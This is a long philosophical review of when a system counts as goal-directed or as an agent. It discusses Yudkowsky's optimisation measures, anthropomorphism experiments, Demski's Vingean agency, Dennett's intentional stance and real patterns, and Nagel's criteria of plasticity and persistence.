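Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimisation process. A commenter objected that his formula counts all the better outcomes that didn't happen, whereas evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with and without an optimiser. If an optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits of optimisation, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there wasn't one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times. In the parcel example, a robot that never misses can't have left the parcel at the eighth-best address, even if that address is much better than a random one.

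As far as I can tell, this objection is correct about optimisation power, but it does not apply to the description-length test. The number of bits needed to encode an outcome under a hypothesis depends only on how probable the hypothesis made that outcome. Comparing description lengths therefore compares the probabilities the commenter wanted, along with the number of bits needed to state each hypothesis. The commenter also accepted that Yudkowsky's claim would hold if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits.

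### Measures that use more than a ranking

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes seems a greater achievement if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the formula gives both cases the same score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore tries using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The scale is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all the numbers, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change the preferences, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimisation.

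The review considers a proposal from John Wentworth's 2021 essay *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Wentworth converts utilities into probabilities, giving more preferred outcomes higher probabilities. Maximising expected utility, the average utility weighted by how likely each outcome is, then amounts to minimising the average number of bits needed to encode the outcome using those probabilities. But the difference in bits between two actions is just their difference in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities doubles this difference, so the proposal doesn't give a fixed scale for optimisation.

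MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also tried measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome and calculating what share of the default total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10, reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible catastrophe worth minus a million to the list raises the score to 1.58 bits. They rejected the measure because it is so sensitive to the worst outcome.

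*Optimisation Measures* sets out six conditions for a good measure of optimisation. The measure should change smoothly with its inputs and ignore both the scale and the zero point of the utilities. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same and higher whenever expected utility is higher. The score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its possible results. The paper proves that a measure meets all six only if it equals expected utility, on some choice of scale, with the default set to zero.

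They started with expected utility and had hoped for a quantity that would reveal something new, as information does in communication theory. Their proof doesn't completely rule out an interesting measure, since someone might find a clever way to set the scale, but they consider the proof "moderately strong evidence" that nobody will.

Yudkowsky's measure violates some of these conditions. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, and are equally likely by default. One plan guarantees the outcome worth 3. Another gives even chances of 0 and 4, so its expected utility is only 2. The first plan scores 0.58 bits, but the second averages 0.79 because the best outcome scores 1.58.

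The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the condition about averages. His measure starts with how far an action shifts probabilities from their defaults, and credits the action only for the smallest shift that would have produced an equally good expected result. The measure meets the other five conditions, but it doesn't give individual outcomes scores that average to the overall score.

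Altair would rather give up utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but that natural selection can move a population up a ranking without making such choices. If he is right, the impossibility result is only a weak objection to Yudkowsky's original measure. All of the proposed measures still need a default and either a ranking or a set of utilities, so nobody can calculate them from a system's behaviour alone.

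### What makes people ascribe minds?

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues studied when people ascribe goals, rather than when they should, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). They proposed that people anthropomorphise things partly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. Their ratings covered consciousness, free will and emotions as well as intentions and desires, so they measured more than the ascription of goals.

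The researchers first asked students about their computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to think the computer had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, the frequency of malfunctions had a correlation of 0.34 with how much the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. Other differences between the computers or their owners might explain these correlations, so the researchers then ran experiments.

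In one study, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including an alarm clock called Clocky. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. People rated how much each gadget seemed to have a mind on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.02 for gadgets described as unpredictable and 1.69 for those described as predictable, both near the bottom of the scale. The descriptions also differed in how much control the owner had, so unpredictability may not have been the only cause of the difference.

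Waytz and colleagues then gave 23 people similar descriptions of gadgets while scanning their brains. On average, the participants rated unpredictable gadgets 2.73 out of five for having a mind of their own, and predictable ones 1.58. The unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that people use when thinking about other minds. This suggests that the participants weren't just using a figure of speech, although the same region has other functions, including processing rewards.

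In another experiment, 55 museum visitors each put ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo through a computer. Asimo answered at random, giving five yeses and five noes, eight yeses and two noes, or two yeses and eight noes. Visitors rated Asimo highest for having a mind when its answers were evenly split, with an average of 1.87 out of five, compared with 1.57 for mostly yes and 1.26 for mostly no. The difference between even and mostly-yes answers was not statistically significant.

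No one in these groups had reason to ascribe a goal to Asimo by Yudkowsky's test. The program ignored the questions, so no goal could have shortened a description of its answers. An observer could save a few bits by noticing that one answer was more common, but this saving is largest for the robots that got the lower ratings. The chess argument applies only when unpredictable moves lead to a predictable outcome, and Asimo's answers didn't lead to any outcome.

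The researchers also varied people's motivation while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. Sixty-three people watched videos of a robot doing tasks such as putting away dishes. Some had to predict what it would do next and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They rated it 2.20 out of seven for having a mind, compared with 1.65 among those who only watched. This supports the idea that people ascribe minds partly because of their own need to predict, but it doesn't show that ascribing a mind helped them predict.

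Their last experiment comes closer to that question. Forty-two people watched videos of a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and had to describe two of them as if they were human and the other two objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described as human, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But Waytz and colleagues measured only how well people thought they could predict, and a false sense of understanding would have produced the same result. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (2024) concludes that people may anthropomorphise things because they are unpredictable, and that doing so may then make those things seem more predictable.

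Later results are mixed. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, had 54 people make head movements with a robot, matched in one session and unmatched in the other. The robot led for half of them and followed for the rest. If unpredictability makes a robot seem more human, people should have rated it as more human when the movements didn't match. Their ratings didn't rise, and the amount of money they gave the robot in a sharing game didn't change either. The researchers couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong or the design unsuitable. Another study, endorsed by PCI RR, which reviews study plans before researchers collect data, failed to replicate the related finding that lonely people anthropomorphise more, but it didn't test unpredictability.

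Randomness alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people attribute a mind to something. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (2023), people rated how much three opponents had a mind, and the roulette wheel scored lowest, followed by the computer and then the human. A wheel is hard to predict, but people know how it works. *Seeing Minds in Others* describes evidence that people explain machines by their intentions when they are very uncertain and have no better explanation. This resembles Yudkowsky's condition that no better description be available, except that people may stop looking for one too early.

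Infants seem to use a cue closer to the one in the chess argument. In *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (2003), Király, Jovanovic and colleagues discuss a theory that infants will ascribe a goal even to unfamiliar actions if the actions vary, reach the same end and have a noticeable effect. Csibra tested a similar idea in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) and found that infants ascribed a goal to a moving box that slightly varied its approach while still taking an efficient path. He concluded that variability of behaviour was the most important behavioural cue. An observer who looked for varied but efficient routes to one end would ascribe a goal to the car on its five trips, but not to Asimo.

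## Does the goal disappear for an observer who can predict every move?

Someone who already knows the rule by which a car chooses its turns does not need to know that it is heading to the station. Writers on the chess argument disagree about whether the car still has a goal for her.

### When Alice knows more than Bob

Abram Demski explained Vingean agency in 2022 with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He may not share her aims, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as he could. He can't work out what she will do, so he can narrow his expectations further only by asking which outcomes serve her aims. Demski named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

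Bob gains little from modelling Alice's beliefs, although most accounts of agents include beliefs as well as goals. Suppose Alice wants some cheese, and Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that it is in the left-hand cupboard. He also thinks she has looked, so he sees a 70% chance that she is certain the cheese is there and a 30% chance that she is certain it isn't. Averaged over these two cases, her probability is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, the same as Bob's. If she then turns left, Bob can conclude that the cheese is there without first inferring that she believes it is.

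Commenters looked for exceptions. In one example, Alice has just invented general relativity, and Bob knows that she believes time and space are relative but has no idea what that means. Bob should keep using Newton's physics for his own predictions, even where it contradicts her. Demski replied that Bob can accept that time and space are relative without understanding it, so he still doesn't need a separate record of her beliefs. Demski was less sure about a case in which Alice fills a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't even divide into equations. Bob might then have to predict her behaviour from her habits, such as a fondness for the letter beta.

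Now suppose that Bob overtakes Alice, because he learns more than she knows or can calculate further. He can predict which cupboard she will open and how she will reach it. Her Vingean agency has vanished for him, although she hasn't changed. (Seeing inside her head might not be enough for this. As one commenter pointed out, there may be no way to find out what a complicated mechanism will do except to run it.)

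Demski describes a spectrum between an Alice who knows more than Bob about everything and an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely. Between these extremes, each knows some things the other doesn't, and Alice's beliefs become useful to Bob. For example, if he saw someone move the cheese while she was out of the room, he can predict that she will look for it in the wrong cupboard.

Demski thinks theorists often neglect the case in which Alice is ahead. They rely on representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which start from all the choices an agent would make, including in situations it will never face. If those choices are consistent in certain ways, the theorem shows that the agent acts as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. The theorist therefore knows every choice before asking what the agent wants, so knowing the goal doesn't help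 predict any of them.

His own example is the ants in his house, which have very little Vingean agency for him because he knows how they find food. But he can easily take a more naive view, and usually does, because it's simpler to assume that ants just find the food. He suggests that a system might count as an agent if it has Vingean agency from *some* perspective. But a sufficiently ignorant observer can fail to predict almost anything, so this definition also needs the other half of the chess argument, which is that the observer must be able to predict the outcome from knowing the aim.

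### Agents whose choices one would copy

In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski turned Bob's attitude to Alice into a formula. Bob *endorses* Alice's beliefs about some event *X* if learning her probability would lead him to adopt it:

Bob's probability of *X*, given that Alice's probability is *p*, equals *p*.

Suppose Alice has seen how a coin landed and Bob hasn't. Bob's probability for heads is 1/2, but if he learned that Alice's was 0.99, his would become 0.99 too. This only requires that she be better informed than he is, even if she is sometimes wrong.

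A similar definition covers actions. Bob sees Alice as an agent with a certain aim if he would copy her choice if he had that aim himself. A weak player who wanted Kasparov to win and could choose his moves for him would do best to pick whatever Kasparov was about to play. Demski's definition avoids the baseline problem he had found in Yudkowsky's measure, because Bob can use his actual beliefs and doesn't have to imagine Alice acting at random.

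The definition also makes agency depend heavily on who is looking. One commenter noted that a strong chess player won't endorse a weaker player's moves, even if an even weaker player would. Another objected that children are "strongly agents", although the commenter could do everything more competently. Demski replied that children count because they surprise him often enough in pursuit of their own goals. For children or animals that don't, he proposed judging from "smaller" perspectives, with less time, memory or data.

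The level of detail also matters. An adult is better than a toddler at picking up a cup, but a commenter pointed out that the adult would probably do worse if he had to choose the force in every muscle. At that level, the adult should endorse the toddler's choices.

Demski also hoped to rank agents by endorsement. If Bob would follow Carol's choice even after hearing Dan's, but not the other way round, then he trusts Carol more. Demski expected such rankings to be consistent, but a commenter found a counterexample. Suppose Bob has to guess how a coin landed. Dan and Carol have both seen it, but Dan gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time and Carol one time in a hundred. Eve says nothing about the coin but always reveals whether Carol is wrong. Bob would follow Dan over Eve, and Carol over Dan. But he wouldn't always follow Carol after hearing from Eve, because when Eve reveals that Carol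 is wrong, he would guess the opposite. So endorsement may not rank agents consistently, even for a single observer.

### Is agency only a failure to predict?

The online essay *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* suggests more bluntly that agency is, in many cases, "a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict". When a program malfunctions, the user feels opposed by a hostile intelligence, while the programmer sees a bug. Computer-controlled characters in a game seem less like agents as the player learns to predict them. The essay doesn't count known randomness as this kind of inability to predict, since someone who knows that a thing behaves randomly has already predicted something about it.

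One commenter described experiencing this from both sides. They had become so good at the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Brawl that they could beat their friends with a few simple rules, such as waiting for a particular dodge and punishing it. It felt like playing against the computer. Then the best player in their state watched a replay of one of the commenter's games and said the commenter played "like a robot, in a bad way".

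But the friends were still trying to win. Another commenter argued that the essay conflates agency, intelligence and personhood, since a player with predictable moves may look stupid but is still making choices. Someone else suggested that the friends seemed robotic because they were predictably *wrong*, and that the stronger player would have recognised good thinking if they had been predictably right. A programmer who had written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food, and knew exactly how it worked, was still willing to say that it had a limited agency.

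The essay's writer stood by the claim, replying that to a superintelligence "we are CPUs without agency". The examples show that many people still call something an agent after they have learned to predict it, so the essay at best proposes a new usage. They can't settle which usage is correct.

### The balloon and the entropy analogy

A commenter on Demski's account didn't see why it was a problem for agency to vanish under close inspection, since any abstraction becomes useless to someone who can perfectly and effortlessly calculate the level below it. Someone who had never seen a helium balloon could use the density of the gases and Archimedes' principle to predict that it would rise. With enough computing power, they could instead start from the velocity and mass of every molecule and find that the air pushes harder on the bottom of the balloon than on the top. Nobody thinks density is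 a doubtful idea because this second calculation is possible.

Demski answered that he was worried about a gap in the theory. Expected utility theory is in many ways the best-developed account of agency, but it makes no empirical predictions and doesn't connect agency with optimisation. He compared this to trying to understand entropy without mentioning uncertainty.

In statistical physics, the entropy of a gas reflects how many arrangements of its molecules are compatible with a few measured quantities, such as volume and energy. For someone who knew the exact arrangement, only one would be possible, so the entropy would be zero. Physicists define temperature by how entropy changes with energy. If they left out uncertainty, they could describe every atom in a balloon but couldn't connect this description with the balloon swelling as it warms. Demski sees a similar gap in the theory of agents,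 which describes agents from a position where every choice is known and so doesn't capture how they steer events towards ends that an observer can foresee without knowing the steps.

The analogy with entropy fits the relational view better than the observer view. Entropy depends on which quantities someone measures, but two engineers with the same gauges will get the same answer, however they choose to think about the gas.

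### Dennett's lectern and Nozick's Martians

Dennett faced the same problem in 1971, when he defined intentional systems by their relation to someone's strategies for predicting them. He declined to say that they "really" have beliefs and desires. A sceptic could call a chess computer's beliefs "Intentional whatnots" and would still predict the same moves. For Dennett, taking the intentional stance was a practical decision, and anyone could refuse to take it towards the computer and "accept its checkmates".

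This invited the conclusion that a machine might have beliefs for most people but not for a good enough engineer. By 1981 Dennett found that conclusion "intolerable". He also had to deal with the opposite worry, that the stance works on everything. His example was the lectern in the lecture room. If the lectern were rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would stay put, which is what it does.

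Dennett ruled out the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would stay where it was and made up a belief and a desire to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour. But this argument depends on what *we* can predict by other means. An observer who could calculate what people will do from their atoms would gain no predictive power from the stance, so the same argument would rule out people too.

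The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised this objection. He imagined Martians so intelligent that humans are to them what thermostats are to clever engineers. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and can predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the tape that will report the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to assume that anyone believes or wants anything. If having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable from the intentional stance, then perhaps people have them only for observers as limited as themselves.

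Dennett answered that these Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. If the Martians don't see that all these movements are interchangeable, they have missed a pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who hasn't understood how an engine works because he doesn't realise that many different devices could serve as the spark plug.

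He then has a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict the outcome of Mrs. Gardner's telephone call. Both predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian reaches this prediction by calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling has heard only one side of the call and knows none of this. His success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how he knew that the person who got out of the car to fetch the bottle would get back in.

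Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. The Martian is competing against the Earthling, so he must already think that the Earthling has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett suggested disguising the Earthling as a Martian to avoid this, but he also concluded that anyone who communicates and makes predictions has to take the intentional stance towards at least some beings, including themselves. The Martians might therefore not apply the idea of belief to humans, but they would still have the idea.

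When Dennett gave the paper at Oxford, someone in the audience pointed out that the Martian could also use physics to predict the Earthling's prediction, and so wouldn't be surprised. Dennett agreed that the Martian would see the words coming, as if on a Ouija board. But he thought the Martian would still be baffled that this piece of machinery could produce a true sentence about the car from so little information about its journey.

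This is persuasive only if the Martian has calculated no more than what will actually happen. That calculation doesn't reveal what Mr. Gardner would have done if the traffic had been worse or the wine shop had been shut, but the Martian could find out by running it again with those conditions changed. After a few thousand runs he would notice, without needing the word "want", that nearly all of them end with two people arriving in the drive with a bottle of wine. The Earthling's successful prediction would then no longer look like magic to him.

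A perfect predictor therefore doesn't need the regularity that the Earthling relies on and can overlook it, but the regularity is still there.

### What makes a pattern real?

The reply to Nozick depends on there being patterns in the world that some observers miss. Dennett (1991) illustrated this in *Real Patterns* with six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program produced them all, printing alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots in every row to make five black bars. It also added random errors, more in some pictures than in others. Dennett called the pattern "bar code". The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture and invisible in the noisiest.

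Anyone can transmit such a picture by listing the dots in order as black or white, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. For a clean picture, stating the bar-code rule and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing shorter than a full listing can specify it.

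Ten bits are enough to give the position of any one exception. If nine dots are wrong, listing them takes 90 bits. Even if the rule takes another 50, the total is 140 bits, compared with 900 for the bit map. But if 90 dots are wrong, the list of exceptions alone is as long as the bit map.

Two of Dennett's pictures had 25% noise. If that means a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them one by one takes 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A better code can still be shorter than the bit map, because a dot with a 1/4 chance of being wrong carries only 0.81 bits of information on average. The best possible code needs about 730 bits plus the rule. The saving disappears when half the dots are wrong.

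Dennett requires the code to work for any picture of this size, so naming one picture "F" and transmitting that letter does not count. There are 2 to the power of 900 such pictures, and distinguishing them all would take names 900 bits long. Yudkowsky's jumbled string of coin tosses fails for the same reason.

Observers differ in which patterns they can find. People easily see the bars in a picture but would struggle to find them in the same data written as letters and digits. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Dennett thinks creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people can't, and that these patterns "would be there all along".

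### A chess player in a world with one law

Dennett's most useful example for the question about perfect predictors is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who knows the current grid can use this rule to work out every future state with certainty.

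Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells changes shape as it moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and program it to play chess against itself. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the Game of Life, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

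An observer could predict this chess player's moves by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew which groups of cells stand for which chess moves could instead look for the best move and predict that. The second method is far faster, but it can fail because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

An observer who can apply the rule instantly is in the same position as the observer who already knew every turn the car would make. Ascribing a goal saves her no bits, so by Yudkowsky's criteria she has no reason to do it.

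Dennett's test gives a different result because it is easier to pass. A description has to be more efficient than the bit map, but it doesn't have to be more efficient than the best description the observer has. The chess pattern therefore passes whatever else the observer knows, which is why Dennett can say that it is still there for the Martians.

### Is the pattern a goal?

Compressibility is a lower standard, and meeting it shows that there is a pattern but not that the pattern is a goal. A bar code pattern made of dots meets it, for example, but nobody thinks that the dots want to form bars.

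Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Its location is objective, but knowing it is useless. He thinks beliefs are more like centres of gravity, which are just as abstract but help people predict how things move. By that standard, a goal has to be useful for prediction as well as objective, and usefulness again depends on who is predicting.

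Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a way to tell goals from other patterns. He says that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response cover all the cases, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing.

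Another animal might get food by digging, chasing, climbing or waiting, with a different sight or smell prompting it each time. These situations are alike in that the animal could do something to get food, and its movements all tend to bring it food. Bennett calls this requirement the *unity condition*. To allow for mistakes, he also counts situations that are relevantly similar, given the animal's senses, to ones in which food is available.

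The condition can also help identify the goal. When a monkey gives a leopard alarm, it may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. Bennett would look for cases where climbing isn't the right response to a leopard. If the monkey still calls when its companions could use the information in some other way, only the second account covers its calls.

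Bennett's condition holds up well in the Martian case. Physics covers every time the animal looks for food, but it also covers every sneeze. To pick out only the food-seeking episodes, the Martians would need the idea of getting food. They could predict each episode without it, but they couldn't say what the episodes have in common.

For the same reason, Bennett denies that thermostats have goals. McCarthy had noticed that thermostats with very different mechanisms share a goal, but this only unites many devices, and any single thermostat always responds to one kind of input in one way. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree and that explanations of this kind have to suit our interests. He still advises Dennett to stop talking about "stances", because the word makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is.

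### Goals without perfect rationality

The intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people often aren't rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, Stich (2011) thinks this is a serious problem for the pattern Dennett describes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, the customer first assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

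Stich also imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who approves an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied that the operation was dangerous, but the proof relied on a theorem that nobody discovered until six months later. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it would have stopped the operation. If we treat Oscar as perfectly rational, we predict his behaviour wrongly, even though it is clear what he wanted.

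Dennett's 1981 answer to this was that the predictor starts from perfect rationality and then "revises downward as circumstances dictate". He granted that the patterns are incomplete, and that when someone is badly confused there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. But he thought there are objective facts about when and why this happens. Stich quotes him as conceding elsewhere that people correct their predictions by learning how others behave, while insisting that this learning rests on a framework of rationality.

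Stich would drop Dennett's framework. He argues that we interpret other people by comparing them with ourselves, so we have no trouble with mistakes we could imagine making and struggle only when someone reasons in a way that is alien to us. This would explain the lemonade stand better than Dennett's account does, but it would also make the success of goal-based prediction depend on how similar the predictor's mind is to the system's, as well as on how much the predictor knows. Martians who reasoned very differently from humans might be bad at predicting us from our goals, however well they could calculate.

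Stich thinks beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, not dependent on the observer. He thinks that if brains turned out to have no such states, people would have no beliefs. He also objects that Dennett's account would count a body operated by remote control from Mars as a believer, as long as it behaved predictably.

### More than one real pattern

In 1991 Dennett took a position between philosophers who wanted beliefs to be more real and those who wanted them to be less. Jerry Fodor held that the pattern in people's behaviour is real only if a matching pattern of structures exists in the brain. Dennett replied with another set of pictures. He started with blurred bands of dots and repeatedly applied a rule that gave each small group of dots the colour of its majority. Sharp bars appeared, although none had been drawn at the start.

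Richard Rorty was closer to the observer view since, as Dennett read him, he thought the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett asked how Rorty could then distinguish talk of beliefs from astrology, which also has enthusiastic followers. He himself answered that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett agreed that a description of the brain could predict more, but he doubted that people would make the effort to use it.

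Dennett illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and effort with two gamblers betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern called bar code and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found a more complicated pattern in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is so easy to use that he can place many more bets and get just as rich. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that which one to use depends on how much errors matter and how much work the calculations take.

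The same can happen when people interpret a person. Brown and Jones might both predict Ella well over many years while disagreeing about some of her beliefs and desires. They might even disagree about whether she will take her own life. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat his own mistake as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice between their accounts would be "up to the observer".

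This is a large but limited concession to the observer view. Dennett lets the observer choose between two interpretations only when both make good predictions.

Critics doubt that the limit is tight enough. Engel (1995) argues in *Le patternalisme de Dennett* that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and complains that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical one. McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that any data set can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, and that if one of these patterns is real, they all are. Dennett's test excludes a pattern whose exceptions take more bits to encode than the pattern saves, but a great many patterns would still pass.

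Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be enough to translate the system's states into it. In the Game of Life, one fairly compact set of rules would match groups of cells to chess moves for every game the machine plays. A program could also match each flicker of an untuned television to a move from one of Kasparov's games, but it would have to contain the whole game and would not work for the next one.

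## Why are coin tosses and rolling balls not goal-directed?

One objection to the chess argument is that many processes that nobody thinks have goals also have predictable ends and unpredictable steps. A participant in Rerunning the Sequences, an online rereading of Yudkowsky's essays, gave the example of a fair coin. We can be confident that about half of a large number of tosses will be heads, even though we can't predict any single toss.

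The gap between the two kinds of prediction is even wider for coin tosses than for chess. A record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin contains 10,000 bits of information, yet the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

Almost anything the coin does will fit the prediction, because about 95% of all possible sequences have a share of heads in that range. On Yudkowsky's measure, landing in the range takes less than a tenth of a bit of optimisation power. A win for Kasparov takes far more, because a player who chose moves at random against Mr. G would hardly ever win.

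Coins also don't correct for disturbances. Suppose someone lays the first 2,000 of 10,000 coins tails up by hand and tosses the rest fairly. The share of heads will be about 40%. If the tossing continues to a million, the share rises to about 49.9%, but only because the 2,000 tails are now a tiny part of the total. The coin never produces extra heads to make up for them, though a gambler who thinks heads are "due" assumes it does.

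### A player that predictably loses

Suppose a computer plays chess against Kasparov by picking its moves at random. Spectators can't predict its moves, but they know it will lose. Losing takes almost no optimisation power, since random moves would lead to it anyway.

The problem with that answer is that a person trying to lose to Kasparov would get the same low score. One way to distinguish this person from the computer is to change the opponent. The computer is as likely to win as to lose against a copy of itself, while the person would still give away pieces and walk into checkmate wherever possible. The spectators' original prediction depended on Kasparov's goal rather than the computer's.

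### The odds of each bounce

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised the same objection by asking whether a pinball machine implies that gravity is a genius. It is very hard to calculate how the ball will bounce off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

Another reader replied that for the pinball machine, knowing the odds of each bounce is enough to work out where the ball will end up. Suppose there are ten rows of bumpers, and each bounce sends the ball down a row with probability 0.6 and up a row, if there is one, with probability 0.4. The ball drops a row every five bounces on average, so it will reach the bottom within 300 bounces more than 99% of the time. We can calculate this without assuming anything about where the ball is heading. For Kasparov, the reader said, one has to know not only the odds of each move but also that he is trying to win.

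This isn't quite right, because an observer with unlimited computing power could work out Kasparov's chance of winning from the exact odds of his moves. The two cases differ in how crude the odds can be while still producing the outcome. The pinball odds ignore which bumper the ball has hit and where that bumper will send it, yet a ball simulated using only those odds still reaches the hole. But a computer that draws its chess moves from a weak spectator's forecast of Kasparov's moves loses, as Yudkowsky's thought experiment showed.

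The same substitution distinguishes a thermostat from a ball. Suppose a householder knows only that the furnace runs for a third of the time in January, and someone replaces the thermostat with a switch that turns the furnace on at random for a third of the time. The house will be too hot on mild days and too cold in a frost. Another reader thought none of these cases was mysterious, because control systems take whatever action is effective at the moment.

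However, the substitution gives different answers for different observers. An engineer whose forecast for the furnace depended on room temperature could use that forecast to run the heating. This suits the relational view, but someone who holds the system view needs a difference between balls and thermostats that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

### Feedback, persistence and independence

Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball before they considered feedback. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. In their scheme, only active behaviour could be purposeful. A ball rolling into a bowl uses energy it got from whoever lifted it to the rim, so its behaviour is passive.

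They also counted an object, such as a soaring bird, as passive if it only controls energy that remains outside it. A wall thermostat seems to fit this description because the fuel burns in the furnace, but the thermostat and furnace together are active.

Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a more general account that would cover people, simple organisms and machines. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that in Nagel's version, a goal-directed system has *plasticity* and *persistence*. Plasticity means it can reach its goal from different starting points and by different paths. Persistence means it adjusts internally to stay on course when disturbed. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. The kidneys get rid of more water if someone drinks a lot, and they retain more if the person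 sweats.

Disturbing a system can also show which of several outcomes is the goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Light, oxygen and danger from predators all vary together in a lake, so ordinary observation can't show which the plankton are following. Experiments with artificial lamps can separate them, and Wright concluded that the goal is to keep the light constant. Okasha thinks the benefit to the plankton is probably something different, like avoiding predators.

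A marble in a bowl has both plasticity and persistence. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. To exclude such cases, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding a condition called *orthogonality*, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the part that makes the correction must be able to vary independently of what it corrects. A room can be cold while the furnace is off, and it takes a thermostat to link the two. But a marble can't be halfway up the side of a bowl without gravity pulling it down. The correction follows from the displacement by physical law, without any special arrangement of parts.

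It's not clear that Nagel's argument works. The marble rolls back because of the bowl's shape as well as gravity, and someone could flatten the bowl just as they could cut the thermostat's wire. Nagel needs a reason to treat the wire as part of how the system is organised but the bowl's shape as fixed background.

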